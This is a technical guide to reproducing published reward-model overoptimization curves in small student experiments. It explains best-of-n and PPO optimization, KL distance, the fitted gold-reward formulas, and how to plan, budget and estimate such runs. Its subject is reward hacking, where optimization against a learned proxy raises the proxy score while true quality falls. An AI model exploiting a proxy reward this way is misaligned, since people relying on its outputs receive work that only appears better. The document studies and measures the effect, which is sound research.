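# Fitting published reward overoptimization curves to small-scale student experiments

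## The published curves and how they were measured

Reward overoptimization is a failure in language model training in which the score that training pushes up keeps rising while the quality it stands for begins to fall. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect at OpenAI and found that quality follows a simple curve with two coefficients. They gave one formula for picking the best of many samples and another for reinforcement learning.

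Their smallest reward models had only 3 million parameters, and coursework now uses language models not much smaller than the one they optimized. Stanford's *RL Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, a project specification, has students fine-tune a model with half a billion parameters. A student who runs a reduced version of the experiment gets a handful of noisy points and has to work out whether they follow the published curve. To do that, the student needs to know exactly what the curve plots, because the zero on its vertical axis is a convention and the values on its horizontal axis often come from a formula instead of a measurement.

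### Policies, reward models and two ways to optimize

A policy is a language model that generates responses. Formally, it is a probability distribution over the possible responses to a prompt. The initial policy is the model before any optimization.

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. It learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, each pair labeled with the preferred response. The usual training loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. If two responses score r1 and r2, the first is preferred with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(r1 − r2))), and training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. This probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, and the reward model's zero point is arbitrary until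 someone sets it.

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to optimize against a reward model. It draws n responses from the initial policy, scores them, and keeps the highest-scoring one. No weights change, and the outcome depends only on how the scores rank the responses. These properties made the method convenient for testing automatic metrics in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020).

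Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, commonly through proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO samples responses, scores them and adjusts the weights to make responses with better-than-expected scores more likely, while limiting how far the policy moves from its recent version. *Safe RLHF* (2023) describes a setup in which the reward model's score is added only at the last token of a response, while every token carries a penalty for drifting from the initial policy. Gao and colleagues set that penalty to zero, except in one group of runs that tested its effect.

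Both methods move the policy away from where it began, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far. To estimate it, responses are sampled from the optimized policy, and each response's probability under that policy is divided by its probability under the initial policy. The divergence is the average natural logarithm of these ratios. It is measured in nats and is zero only if the two policies agree. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives a special case in which a policy keeps sampling from the initial policy until a response falls in some favoured subset. Its divergence is minus the logarithm of that subset's probability, so a policy that keeps only the top 1 per cent of responses has a divergence of about 4.6 nats.

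For reinforcement learning, the experimenter has to estimate the divergence from samples. For best-of-n there is a formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula gives a divergence of 0.19 nats at n = 2, 3.2 at n = 64, 5.9 at n = 1,000 and 10.0 at n = 60,000. At large n, each additional nat requires about 2.7 times as many samples. The formula is only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, though many papers treat it as exact. In their counterexample, a policy has two equally likely responses, so the true divergence can never exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when the same response is unlikely to appear twice among the n samples, which is usually the case for long free-form answers but may not be for one-word answers.

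Gao and colleagues plot gold reward against the distance d, the square root of the KL divergence for a whole response. They took the square root from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which explains it by a series expansion. A small change in the policy changes the reward in proportion to its size but changes the divergence in proportion to its size squared, because the divergence is at its minimum, zero, for the starting policy. Reward should therefore rise roughly linearly with d, at least early on, and it did in that paper's reinforcement learning runs.

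*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that the early rise cannot be much steeper than this if the rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed. Under that assumption, no policy at divergence K can gain more than √(2K) standard deviations, or about 1.41 standard deviations per unit of d = √K. Real reward scores are not quite normal (scores for all four prompts examined in the paper had a longer tail on the low side), so this limit is approximate. Still, a best-of-n curve that starts out much steeper than 1.4 probably has a mistake in its units.

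### A gold reward model in place of people

Measuring these curves with human judges would cost too much, since a fit needs many points and small effects need many labels per point. Gao and colleagues instead used a gold reward model, a fixed model with 6 billion parameters whose scores they defined as the ground truth.

A 1.2-billion-parameter policy from the GPT-3 family, already fine-tuned on human demonstrations, generated pairs of responses to a broad range of instructions. The gold reward model scored both responses, and the team always labelled the higher-scoring one "preferred", however small the margin. These deterministic labels gave less noisy results than labels drawn at random according to the size of the margin. The team generated 100,000 comparisons this way, held out 10 per cent to measure validation loss, and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion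 parameters on the remaining 90,000. They then optimized the policy against one proxy at a time, by best-of-n or PPO, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold reward model.

Raw scores from different reward models are not comparable, so after the experiments each model's scores were shifted to give the initial policy an average of zero, and the gold scores were rescaled to a variance of one. The proxy scores were also rescaled so that a given score difference expressed the right degree of confidence. These adjustments do not affect best-of-n because they preserve the ranking of responses. The vertical axis of the gold-reward curve therefore shows the change from the initial policy's average score, in gold standard deviations. The paper does not specify whether the standard deviation is taken over responses to a single prompt or over all prompts together. The two can differ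 a good deal when some prompts draw higher scores than others, so a student has to choose one and report the choice.

Overoptimization here means that proxy reward keeps rising while gold reward falls. Lambert's *Over Optimization* distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does worse on new examples of the same task by the same metric. An overoptimized policy really has improved on the proxy, but those gains no longer bring it closer to the goal, so checking proxy reward on fresh prompts will not expose the problem.

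The curve is a mean over many prompts, and single prompts behave erratically. Gao and colleagues print the answers that best-of-n selected for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", using a proxy with 12 million parameters:

| n | Selected answer, in brief | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Muddled remarks about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe | 0.03 | −0.02 |
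| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy score never drops because the pool of candidates only grows. The gold score goes up, down and up again. Messy curves from a plot of five prompts match the original team's results.

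The last row also shows how far a gold reward model is from a human judge, since the model ranks the pothole above the sponge. In the LessWrong post *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, Gao (posting as leogao) states that the setup captures only the harm from optimizing a learned model instead of the ground truth behind it. Any mismatch between that ground truth and what people want lies outside the experiment. The conference version, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023), adds that the method can only give a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably gets worse as the proxy approaches the gold reward model in size. This matters for small replications, where the two models may well be close in size.

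### The two formulas

Write R for the mean gold reward at distance d. For best-of-n,

R = d(alpha − beta·d)

and for reinforcement learning,

R = d(alpha − beta·log d)

The logarithm is natural, each method has its own alpha and beta, and R is zero at d = 0. The team chose both formulas empirically, by trying candidates on their data. They then used the best-of-n formula to predict results at larger n before measuring them, and the formula still fit.

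The best-of-n formula expands to alpha·d − beta·d², a parabola through the origin. Alpha is the slope at the origin, in standard deviations of gold reward per unit of distance, and beta sets how fast that slope falls as d grows.

The reinforcement learning formula is harder to interpret. Its correction term, beta·d·log d, grows only a little faster than d, so the curve bends over more gently. Alpha is most simply read as the gold reward at d = 1, where the logarithm is zero. It is not the starting slope, because the slope is alpha − beta − beta·log d, which grows without limit as d approaches zero. Gao and colleagues concede in a footnote that the form probably fails near the origin. Below d = 1 the logarithm is negative, so the beta term adds to the reward instead of subtracting from it. Early checkpoints, at small d, can therefore distort a fit, and coefficients from two runs are comparable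 only if d is measured the same way in both, for instance per response and in nats.

A student also cannot compare one method's coefficients with the other's, because reinforcement learning produces far more divergence for the same effect, about ten times as much according to Lambert in *Lecture 9*. Some of that divergence is unrelated to reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, without using d, the two methods looked much more alike.

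The 2022 paper suggests what alpha and beta might each represent. If the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, selecting for a high proxy score partly selects for high noise. If the gold score and the noise are both normally distributed, the expected gain in gold reward is a fixed fraction of the gain in proxy score. That fraction is the gold variance divided by the sum of the gold and noise variances. For example, if the noise has a third of the gold variance, the gold gain is 1/(1 + 1/3), or three quarters, of the proxy gain. A fixed fraction makes the gold-reward curve less steep but cannot turn it downwards. The paper therefore interprets the gap between the slope of the proxy curve and alpha as the amount of selection on noise.

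The downturn needs another cause, and the proposed explanation for beta is that the proxy fails outside its training distribution. For example, longer answers may be better in all the comparisons used to train the proxy. Optimization then pushes the policy towards lengths beyond those in the training data, where extra length no longer helps but still raises the proxy score.

This explanation is reasonable but has little direct evidence, because no experiment in the paper varies noise and distribution shift separately. A commenter on LessWrong doubted that the effects would split so neatly between two terms, and leogao agreed that everything beyond the simple noise case is "a bit blurry". The 2023 version by Gao and colleagues keeps the interpretation of alpha but omits the one for beta. A student can fit and report both coefficients without taking a position on this explanation.

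### Where the curves peak

The peak is where the slope of the gold-reward curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is alpha − 2·beta·d, so with alpha and beta positive

d at the peak = alpha/(2·beta)

and putting this back into the formula gives alpha²/(2·beta) − alpha²/(4·beta), so

R at the peak = alpha²/(4·beta)

For reinforcement learning, the slope alpha − beta − beta·log d is zero when log d = alpha/beta − 1, so

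d at the peak = exp(alpha/beta − 1)

At that distance the bracket in the formula, alpha − beta·log d, comes to exactly beta, which leaves

R at the peak = beta·d, with d taken at the peak

Changing the unit of gold reward multiplies alpha and beta by the same factor. In both formulas, this changes the height of the peak but not its location, so location is safer to compare across experiments with different gold reward models.

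In the original, the caption to the plot of predicted maximum best-of-n gold scores mistakenly gives the expression alpha/(2·beta), which is the location of the peak, not its height. The conference version repeats the caption unchanged.

With invented coefficients of alpha = 0.8 and beta = 0.2 for best-of-n, the gold reward curve peaks at d = 0.8/0.4 = 2, which is 4 nats, or n of about 147. The peak height is 0.64/0.8 = 0.8 gold standard deviations, whereas the caption's expression would give 2. At n = 1,000, the distance is 2.43 and the gold reward is still 0.76. Going from 147 samples per prompt to 1,000 therefore lowers gold reward by about 0.04 standard deviations, a drop that noise could easily hide in a small experiment. The curve does not return to zero until d = 4, or 16 nats, which would take about 24 million samples per prompt.

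Reinforcement learning gets past the peak more easily than best-of-n, but the location of its peak is much more sensitive to the coefficients. With alpha = 0.6 and beta = 0.2, again invented for illustration, the peak is at d = exp(2) = 7.39, or about 55 nats, with a height of 0.2 × 7.39 = 1.48. Raising beta by 10%, to 0.22, moves the peak to d = 5.63, or about 32 nats, with a height of 1.24. The same 10% increase in the best-of-n example would move the peak only from 4 nats to 3.3. A small error in beta can therefore shift the predicted stopping point of a PPO run by tens of nats.

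### Three claims a small run might reproduce

The statement "my run follows the published curve" can mean three things, each requiring more evidence than the last: that gold reward rises and then falls, that it does so according to the published formula, or that the formula's alpha and beta change from one proxy to the next as they did in the original.

To show the rise and fall, a student needs mean gold reward to end below its maximum by more than the measurement error while proxy reward is still rising. An experiment may not produce this result. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a minimal counterexample in which the proxy equals the gold reward plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but the ranking of responses is correct, so best-of-n against this proxy never does systematic harm. The same work cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) in which gold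 reward can improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover, depending on conditions. If a curve never turns down, the proxy may be good, or the largest n tested may have been too small.

The formula is a stronger claim, and a good-looking fit through six points is weak evidence for it, because a parabola through the origin has two free coefficients and will pass close to almost any single smooth hump. Testing the formula requires points spread well over d and on both sides of the peak, and a comparison with rival formulas fitted to the same points.

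Reproducing the trend in the coefficients requires the most data. In the original paper, the best-of-n alpha and beta changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with proxy size, while for reinforcement learning a single alpha worked for every size. Each point on such a trend comes from fitting a whole curve. A student therefore needs several proxies, with errors in alpha and beta smaller than the differences between proxies, and more than one training run per proxy to measure how much the coefficients vary by chance.

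A less demanding alternative to tracking alpha and beta is to measure only the height of the peak. Aouad and colleagues did this with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They recorded the highest mean gold reward each proxy reached over a grid of n up to 8,192, and studied how it changed with the amount of preference data. This method needs no formula, but its estimates tend to be slightly too high, because the maximum of several noisy means favours those with random upward errors.

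## Planning a small experiment that can show the rise and the fall

Choices made before sampling starts largely determine whether gold reward visibly falls in a small experiment. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) is the most useful open template. It rebuilt the original experiment from public models and data to test whether combining several proxies reduces overoptimization. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) used the same gold reward model and a smaller policy to study repeated cycles of collecting comparisons, training a proxy and optimizing against it. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) counted correct answers instead of using a gold reward model.

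| Setup | Gold reward | Policy | Proxies | Comparisons | Optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 6B reward model | 1.2B | 3M to 3B | 90,000 | n up to 60,000; PPO |
| Coste and colleagues | 7B reward model | 1.4B | 7M, 44M, 1.3B | 46,000 | n up to 12,500; PPO |
| Wolf and colleagues | The same 7B model | 410M | 70M, 160M | 1,000 per round | PPO only |
| Yu and colleagues | Correct final answer | 3B | Public reward models | None | n up to 512 |

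### Gold reward model

The gold reward model should be much larger than the proxies, so that it captures distinctions they miss. Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold model, more than five times the size of their largest proxy. It was trained on human preferences and comes from AlpacaFarm, a public package of instructions and models for simulating human feedback.

A 7B gold reward model takes a lot of memory and compute. At two bytes per parameter, its weights alone take 14 GB of GPU memory, and it has to process every stored response once. The arithmetic is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so scoring a response with a 7B model takes about five times the arithmetic of generating it with a 1.4B policy, and 17 times that of a 410M policy. Generation uses the hardware less efficiently because tokens are produced one at a time, but a smaller policy still saves less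 time than its size suggests, because the scoring takes just as long. A gold reward model of about a billion parameters would need a seventh of the arithmetic for scoring and still be more than 20 times the size of a 44M proxy.

Checking whether an answer is correct takes almost no compute and can serve as the gold reward. Yu and colleagues had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small public model, answer the school maths problems in the GSM8K benchmark. They used a public reward model trained on the OASST conversation data to pick the best of n answers, and gave a gold reward of one for a correct answer and zero otherwise. Accuracy peaked at 79.3 per cent, then fell to 71.5 per cent at n = 512, and sampling up to that n is within a student's budget. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of harder reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from a peak of 17.3 per cent to 1.7 per cent.

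These large falls come from a different experiment, in which the proxy never learned from labels based on correctness. They therefore combine the errors of a learned model with the difference between an answer people like and an answer that is right. The design can show a rise and a fall, but not how the coefficients change with the number of gold-labelled comparisons, because there are none. The falls also need converting from percentage points to standard deviations of the gold reward. If the initial policy is right 70 per cent of the time (an illustrative figure), the standard deviation over all responses is √(0.7 × 0.3) = 0.46, so a drop of 7.8 percentage points is 0.17 gold standard deviations.

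### Policy

A small policy takes less compute to train and should work nearly as well for this experiment. When Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the smaller policy's gold reward rose more before the peak. Wolf and colleagues cite this result to justify using a 410M-parameter policy from the Pythia family of open models. This is an extrapolation, since Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes, both larger than 410M.

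The policy needs to be able to follow instructions before the experiment begins. Coste and colleagues first fine-tuned both their 1.4B Pythia policy and the models that became proxies on 10,000 demonstrations from AlpacaFarm. Without this step, much of the early gain in gold reward may come from selecting the few responses that attempt the task.

Sampling settings are part of the policy too. For best-of-n, Coste and colleagues sampled responses of up to 256 tokens at temperature 1.0, drawing each token only from the most likely candidates that together held 90 per cent of the probability. They removed that restriction for PPO training, so the two methods started from slightly different distributions. A student who wants to put both on one plot should use the same settings for both and keep them fixed while the response pool grows.

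### Proxy sizes

Coste and colleagues made their proxies from Pythia models of 14M, 70M and 1.4B parameters. They replaced the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single score, which reduced the models to 7M, 44M and 1.3B parameters. Wolf and colleagues started from the published checkpoint of the 44M model but call it 70M, after the original Pythia model, so a student comparing sizes across papers should check which count each paper uses.

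Very small proxies may learn nothing. Gao and colleagues trained two with fewer than 3 million parameters, found accuracy close to chance and left both out. A 1.3B proxy takes much more compute to train and run, and its gold reward is likely to peak at a larger n. A 44M proxy is a sensible choice for a first experiment, and a 7M proxy can be added for comparison if the budget allows.

Training one size several times is better than training many sizes once. Coste and colleagues trained five proxies per setting on the same data, changing only the random seed, which set the scoring layer's starting weights and the order of the data. Among five 44M proxies trained on clean labels, the one with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize, while some with lower losses did. Validation loss therefore does not reliably predict which proxy will produce a fall, and a single proxy may behave unlike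 the others of its size.

### Number of comparisons

Comparisons take little compute when a model supplies the labels. Each one needs two responses and two gold scores, so the 46,000 in the template need 92,000 responses. The evaluation pool budgeted below has nine times as many. A student can therefore produce a large set once and train on subsets of it. The minimum set size matters more than the maximum, since Gao and colleagues saw little improvement over chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

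The template's proxies reached 60 to 75 per cent accuracy on validation comparisons. A student can check a new proxy against that range before spending money on a response pool, because a proxy at 50 per cent selects responses almost at random. The student should measure accuracy against the gold reward model's unflipped labels. If 25 per cent of the labels are flipped, as Coste and colleagues did in some runs to imitate disagreement between human annotators, even a perfect proxy would match only 75 per cent of the flipped set.

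### Evaluation prompts

The number of prompts determines how small a fall the experiment can detect. If the gold reward of the selected response has a standard deviation of 1 across prompts, its mean has a standard error of 1/√200, or about 0.07, with 200 prompts and about 0.03 with 1,000. Comparing two values of n on the same prompts cancels some of this variation, so these figures are somewhat conservative.

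Coste and colleagues used 1,000 prompts for best-of-n. Wolf and colleagues tested their PPO policies on 2,000 held-out instructions every 300 steps, which makes 20 checkpoints and 40,000 responses over 6,000 steps. That is far fewer responses than a best-of-n pool needs, but each PPO curve also requires its own training run. For both methods, the evaluation prompts should be absent from the proxy's training data, and every proxy should be tested on the same prompts.

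### Range of n

Distance grows very slowly with n. The table uses the KL formula from the previous section, and its last two columns give gold reward for two invented proxies. Both have alpha = 0.8, and beta is 0.15 for the stronger proxy and 0.30 for the weaker one.

| n | KL (nats) | d | Illustrative gold reward, beta = 0.15 | Illustrative gold reward, beta = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
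| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 2.13 | 1.02 | 0.34 |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 2.44 | 1.06 | 0.17 |
| 4,096 | 7.32 | 2.71 | 1.07 | −0.03 |
| 12,500 | 8.43 | 2.90 | 1.06 | −0.21 |

With beta = 0.15, the peak is at d = 0.8/0.3 = 2.67, which is 7.1 nats, or about n = 3,300. A run that stops at n = 256 shows a curve that rises and levels off, and the student might conclude that overoptimization does not occur with this proxy. Continuing to n = 12,500 hardly helps, because gold reward is then only 0.01 below its peak. With beta = 0.30, the peak is at about n = 15, and by n = 256 gold reward is already 0.19 below it.

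Rewriting the best-of-n formula around its peak shows how far a run has to go:

fall from the peak = beta × (d − d at the peak)²

A student can set the fall to the smallest drop the experiment could detect and solve for d. With 200 prompts, a fall of 0.2 is about three standard errors. To reach it, the weaker proxy needs d = 1.33 + √(0.2/0.30) = 2.15, or n of about 275. The stronger one needs d = 2.67 + √(0.2/0.15) = 3.82, or about 6 million samples per prompt. No student can afford that many samples, so the proxy has to be weak enough for the fall to begin early.

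### What the open reproduction showed

Coste and colleagues found overoptimization hard to observe with clean labels, even at n = 12,500, so all the best-of-n curves in their reproduction come from proxies trained with 25 per cent of the labels flipped.

The reproduction, in Appendix E of their paper, is qualitative. It shows best-of-n gold reward for several proxy sizes with the data fixed at 46,000 prompts, and for several amounts of data with a 44M proxy. Each of these curves averages five seeds. The PPO experiments vary only the amount of data, also with a 44M proxy, and use three runs per setting. The curves follow trends similar to the original ones, including greater overoptimization as PPO continues.

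The appendix does not fit either published formula, so it provides no alpha or beta to compare with the originals. It also does not vary policy size, vary proxy size under PPO, or predict results at large n from results at small n, as Gao and colleagues did. It is good evidence that the rise and fall occurs with open models and that more data and larger proxies shift the curves in the expected direction, but it does not test the exact shape of the curve.

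Wolf and colleagues add evidence that the fall still occurs at an even smaller scale. In their first round, with a 410M policy and proxies trained on 1,000 comparisons, gold reward turned negative beyond about 200 nats. They ran eight random seeds for most configurations and averaged the results within bands of KL divergence. They also did not test best-of-n or fit coefficients, so their results help show whether PPO gold reward collapses at this scale but provide little evidence about the published formulas.

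### A student budget

The response pool took the most compute in the template. Coste and colleagues used about 700 hours on A100s, a type of data-centre GPU, to generate 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and score them with both reward models. That is about 18,000 responses per GPU hour.

A student might plan, for illustration, on 200 prompts with 4,096 responses each and an average length of 100 tokens:

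200 × 4,096 = 819,200 responses

819,200 × 100 = 81.9 million tokens

At the template's rate, this would take about 46 A100 hours. If an A100 hour cost $2, for example, the experiment would cost $92, compared with $1,400 for the full template. A smaller policy and shorter responses should lower the cost, as should an inference library such as vLLM, which Yu and colleagues used to generate their samples.

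The same pool of responses can be used for every proxy, because neither the responses nor their gold scores depend on the proxy. To add another 44M proxy, the student only needs to train it and run it once over the stored text, without generating new responses or rerunning the 7B model. The student should therefore save the full text of every response along with its scores.

The same 819,200 responses could be spread over 800 prompts with 1,024 responses each. For the weaker invented proxy, this reduces the measured fall from 0.56 to 0.36 but halves the standard error from 0.07 to 0.035, so the fall is slightly easier to establish. Doubling the largest n from 4,096 to 8,192 would double the cost and extend d only from 2.71 to 2.83. Once the range of n clearly passes the peak, extra money is better spent on more prompts than on a larger n.

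A pilot can locate the peak before the student generates the full pool of responses. With 20 prompts and 1,024 responses each, it uses 2.5 per cent of the budgeted responses. The results will be too noisy to fit a curve, but if gold reward is still climbing steeply at n = 1,024, the student should weaken the proxy first.

### Cheaper ways to get a curve

The simplest way to reach the peak in a small experiment is to weaken the proxy by making it smaller, training it on fewer comparisons or flipping some labels. Flipping labels needs no new models or data, and it worked for Coste and colleagues. But in the original experiment the labels always followed the gold score, so coefficients from a run with flipped labels are best compared with those from runs with the same share of flipped labels. It is best to make only one of these changes at a time, because a proxy weakened in all three ways may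 end up near chance, and its curve will then fall without rising first.

A scripted gold reward removes the need for the 7B model. A short program scores each response by a rule, so it can label any number of comparisons at once and has no weights to load. The rule must be hard enough that the proxy learns it imperfectly. If gold reward were simply the number of full stops, a small network might learn to rank responses almost correctly, leaving little to overoptimize, and many pairs would tie. A more promising rule, which recreates the length example from the previous section, rewards length up to 60 words and penalizes it beyond that, while nearly all the training responses are shorter than that.

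This tests the whole pipeline with real text and a real learned proxy. But the student chose where the downturn begins, so the fitted beta describes the rule and the training data more than reward models in general. A small sentiment classifier is a compromise, since its judgements are harder to imitate than a word count. The student should convert its output from a probability to log-odds, because probabilities bunch up near 1 and would artificially flatten the top of the curve.

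A numerical simulation can show the rise and fall without a language model. For example, each simulated response can be a number z drawn from a standard normal distribution, with a proxy score of z and a gold score of z − 0.2z². The gold score rises with z until z = 2.5, then falls. Best-of-n selects the largest of n draws, which averages about 2.5 at n = 100 and 3.85 at n = 10,000. The average gold score is then about 1.36 standard deviations above its average before selection at n = 100, but only 1.03 above it at n = 10,000, where one standard deviation of the gold score is 1.04.

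The resulting curve is close to the published parabola because the average of the largest draw stays near 1.3 times d over this whole range. The parabola follows from the simulation's assumptions, so this match is not evidence for it. The simulation is useful for rehearsal because a laptop can generate 200 prompts with 4,096 values each in about a second. Repeating this a hundred times shows how much the fitted alpha and beta vary when the true curve stays the same. The simulated data also has a known peak, which can be used to test the fitting code before a 46-hour run. Code that cannot recover that peak will not find the peak in the real data either.

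### What existing courses ask for

Several courses teach parts of this experiment, but the assignments below don't produce a gold-reward curve. ARENA, a training programme for AI safety engineers, has a notebook on reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the version scheduled by arena-in-12-weeks' *PPO and RLHF*, a guide to the programme's material, students train a policy on a scripted reward that counts full stops. As an optional extension, they compare matched runs with and without a KL penalty. The policy learns to produce abbreviations, decimals and choppy sentences, so overoptimization is visible in the text. But the exercise optimizes the scripted reward directly and has no separate gold reward to plot.

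*Assignment 7* in Carnegie Mellon's LLM Systems course comes closer. Students train a reward model based on DistilBERT, a small text encoder, on human preference data and then optimize GPT-2 against it. The reward model must reach at least 60 per cent validation accuracy, the bottom of the template's range. Students plot reward during training and its distribution before and after, and the handout warns that gibberish may score highly. To turn this into a gold-reward experiment, a student could relabel the preference pairs with a larger public reward model, retrain the DistilBERT proxy on the new labels, and score saved checkpoints with both models. Generating the pairs with GPT-2 itself, as Gao and colleagues did with their own policy, would be better still.

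In the main alignment assignment of Stanford's CS336 (2025), students train models on maths problems with verified rewards, so there is no learned proxy. The course's optional supplement covers preference data, but it uses direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. In the course that accompanies the online book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert spends part of a lecture on the original curves and how Gao and colleagues made them, but doesn't set an exercise on them.

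None of these courses publishes fitted values of alpha and beta, so the evidence on reduced-scale curves comes from research groups. Even their smallest setups used a policy with several hundred million parameters and, in most cases, a 7B gold reward model. A student who publishes the coefficients and the response pool would add data that this course material lacks.

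## Measuring and fitting the best-of-n curve

A best-of-n curve takes one round of sampling followed by some bookkeeping. The student

1. samples N responses to each evaluation prompt from the initial policy to build the response pool,
2. scores every response with both the proxy and the gold reward model,
3. sorts each prompt's responses by proxy score,
4. computes, for each n, the average gold score of the responses that best-of-n would select, and averages this over prompts,
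5. subtracts the value at n = 1, which is the plain average of the pool, and divides by the gold standard deviation,
6. computes d for each n and fits alpha and beta.

The first two steps take nearly all the compute. The remaining steps run on a laptop in seconds, but most of the mistakes that produce a wrong alpha or beta happen in them. Powers of two are convenient values for n because they are spaced fairly evenly in d.

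### Estimating every n from one pool

Measuring best-of-256 by repeatedly drawing 256 new responses and keeping the highest-scoring one wastes most of the information in the responses. A pool of 4,096 responses to a prompt splits into 16 such groups, which gives only 16 winners, but the same responses could form a vast number of other groups of 256.

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, needed to predict how people would rate the best of n answers from a question-answering model, and they averaged over every possible group instead. This takes no extra sampling, only counting. Rank a prompt's responses by proxy score, from 1 for the lowest to N for the highest. The response with rank i wins a group of n exactly when the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 responses below it. Its share of the wins is therefore

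w(i, n) = C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The estimate for the prompt is the sum of each response's gold score times its weight. It is unbiased, meaning that its average over many pools equals the true value, because every group of n is itself a fair trial of best-of-n. Gao and colleagues used this estimator for all their intermediate values of n, as did Coste and colleagues.

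Here is a complete example with N = 4 and invented gold scores:

| Rank by proxy score | Gold score (illustrative) | Weight, n = 1 | Weight, n = 2 | Weight, n = 3 | Weight, n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1/4 | 2/6 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 1/4 | 3/6 | 3/4 | 1 |
| Estimated gold reward | | 0.175 | 0.433 | 0.425 | 0.300 |

For n = 2 there are six possible pairs. The response ranked first by proxy score is selected from three of them, the second from two, the third from one, and the fourth from none. Subtracting the value at n = 1 leaves gains of 0.26, 0.25 and 0.13 for n = 2, 3 and 4, so the gold score rises and then falls even in this small pool. The response with the highest proxy score is only the second best by gold score, and its weight increases with n.

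The weights come from the proxy ranking and multiply the gold scores. Code that sorts by gold score instead will produce a curve that never falls. Applying the same weights to the proxy scores gives the proxy curve. That curve never falls under best-of-n, so only the gold curve has to be tested for a decline.

The binomial coefficients cause a practical problem, since C(4096, 256) is far too large for ordinary floating-point numbers. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) cancels the common factors and writes each weight as a product of modest fractions. That paper estimates the maximum of a single reward, so it sorts and sums the same scores, and anyone borrowing its code has to separate the two. A shorter route starts at the top response, whose weight is n/N, and works down:

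w(i − 1, n) = w(i, n) × (i − n)/(i − 1)

For N = 4 and n = 2 this gives 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 and 0, as in the table.

Ties need care when the proxy gives coarse scores or the pool contains duplicate responses. A sorting routine breaks ties by storage order, which arbitrarily favours some responses. *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) averages the weights over each block of tied responses, which is equivalent to breaking ties at random.

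### Why the largest values of n are noisy

At n = N, the top response has a weight of 1 and all the others have a weight of 0, so the estimate for each prompt is the gold score of a single response, however large the pool is. At smaller n, the weight spreads over more responses.

A rough measure of that spread is one divided by the sum of the squared weights. It gives the number of equally weighted responses that would average out the scatter in gold scores just as well. When n is more than a handful, it is close to 2N/n − 1. For a pool of 4,096:

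| n | Effective number of responses per prompt |
|---|---|
| 256 | 31 |
| 512 | 15 |
| 1,024 | 7 |
| 2,048 | 3 |
| 4,096 | 1 |

At n = 256, the estimator gets the equivalent of 31 responses from a pool that yields only 16 separate groups. That advantage disappears as n approaches N. Aouad and colleagues had 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts and took n up to 8,192, so their last point is based on 128 responses out of more than a million. A student with a pool of 4,096 might fit the curve only up to n = 1,024 and plot the later points with their wider error bars. If the peak lies beyond n = 1,024, the later points are worth including in the fit with less weight.

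Adding prompts makes the estimate more precise at every n. A larger pool reduces only the scatter within prompts, not the variation that arises when some prompts gain far more from selection than others.

The concentration of weight also determines which responses affect the curve most. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes each response by its proxy quantile u, which runs from 0 for the lowest-scoring response to 1 for the highest. Best-of-n selects quantile u with density n·u^(n−1), which is the large-pool version of the weights above. At n = 64, nearly half of the selected responses come from the top 1 per cent by proxy score. A proxy can therefore rank typical pairs of responses well and still produce a falling curve if it misranks only the responses it scores highest.

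### The distance axis

The same density explains the KL formula given in the first section. Under the initial policy, the quantile is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Under best-of-n its density is n·u^(n−1). The divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two:

KL = log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u under best-of-n)

That average is −1/n, so the result is log n − (n − 1)/n. This doesn't depend on the policy, the proxy or the prompt, so d can be computed from n alone.

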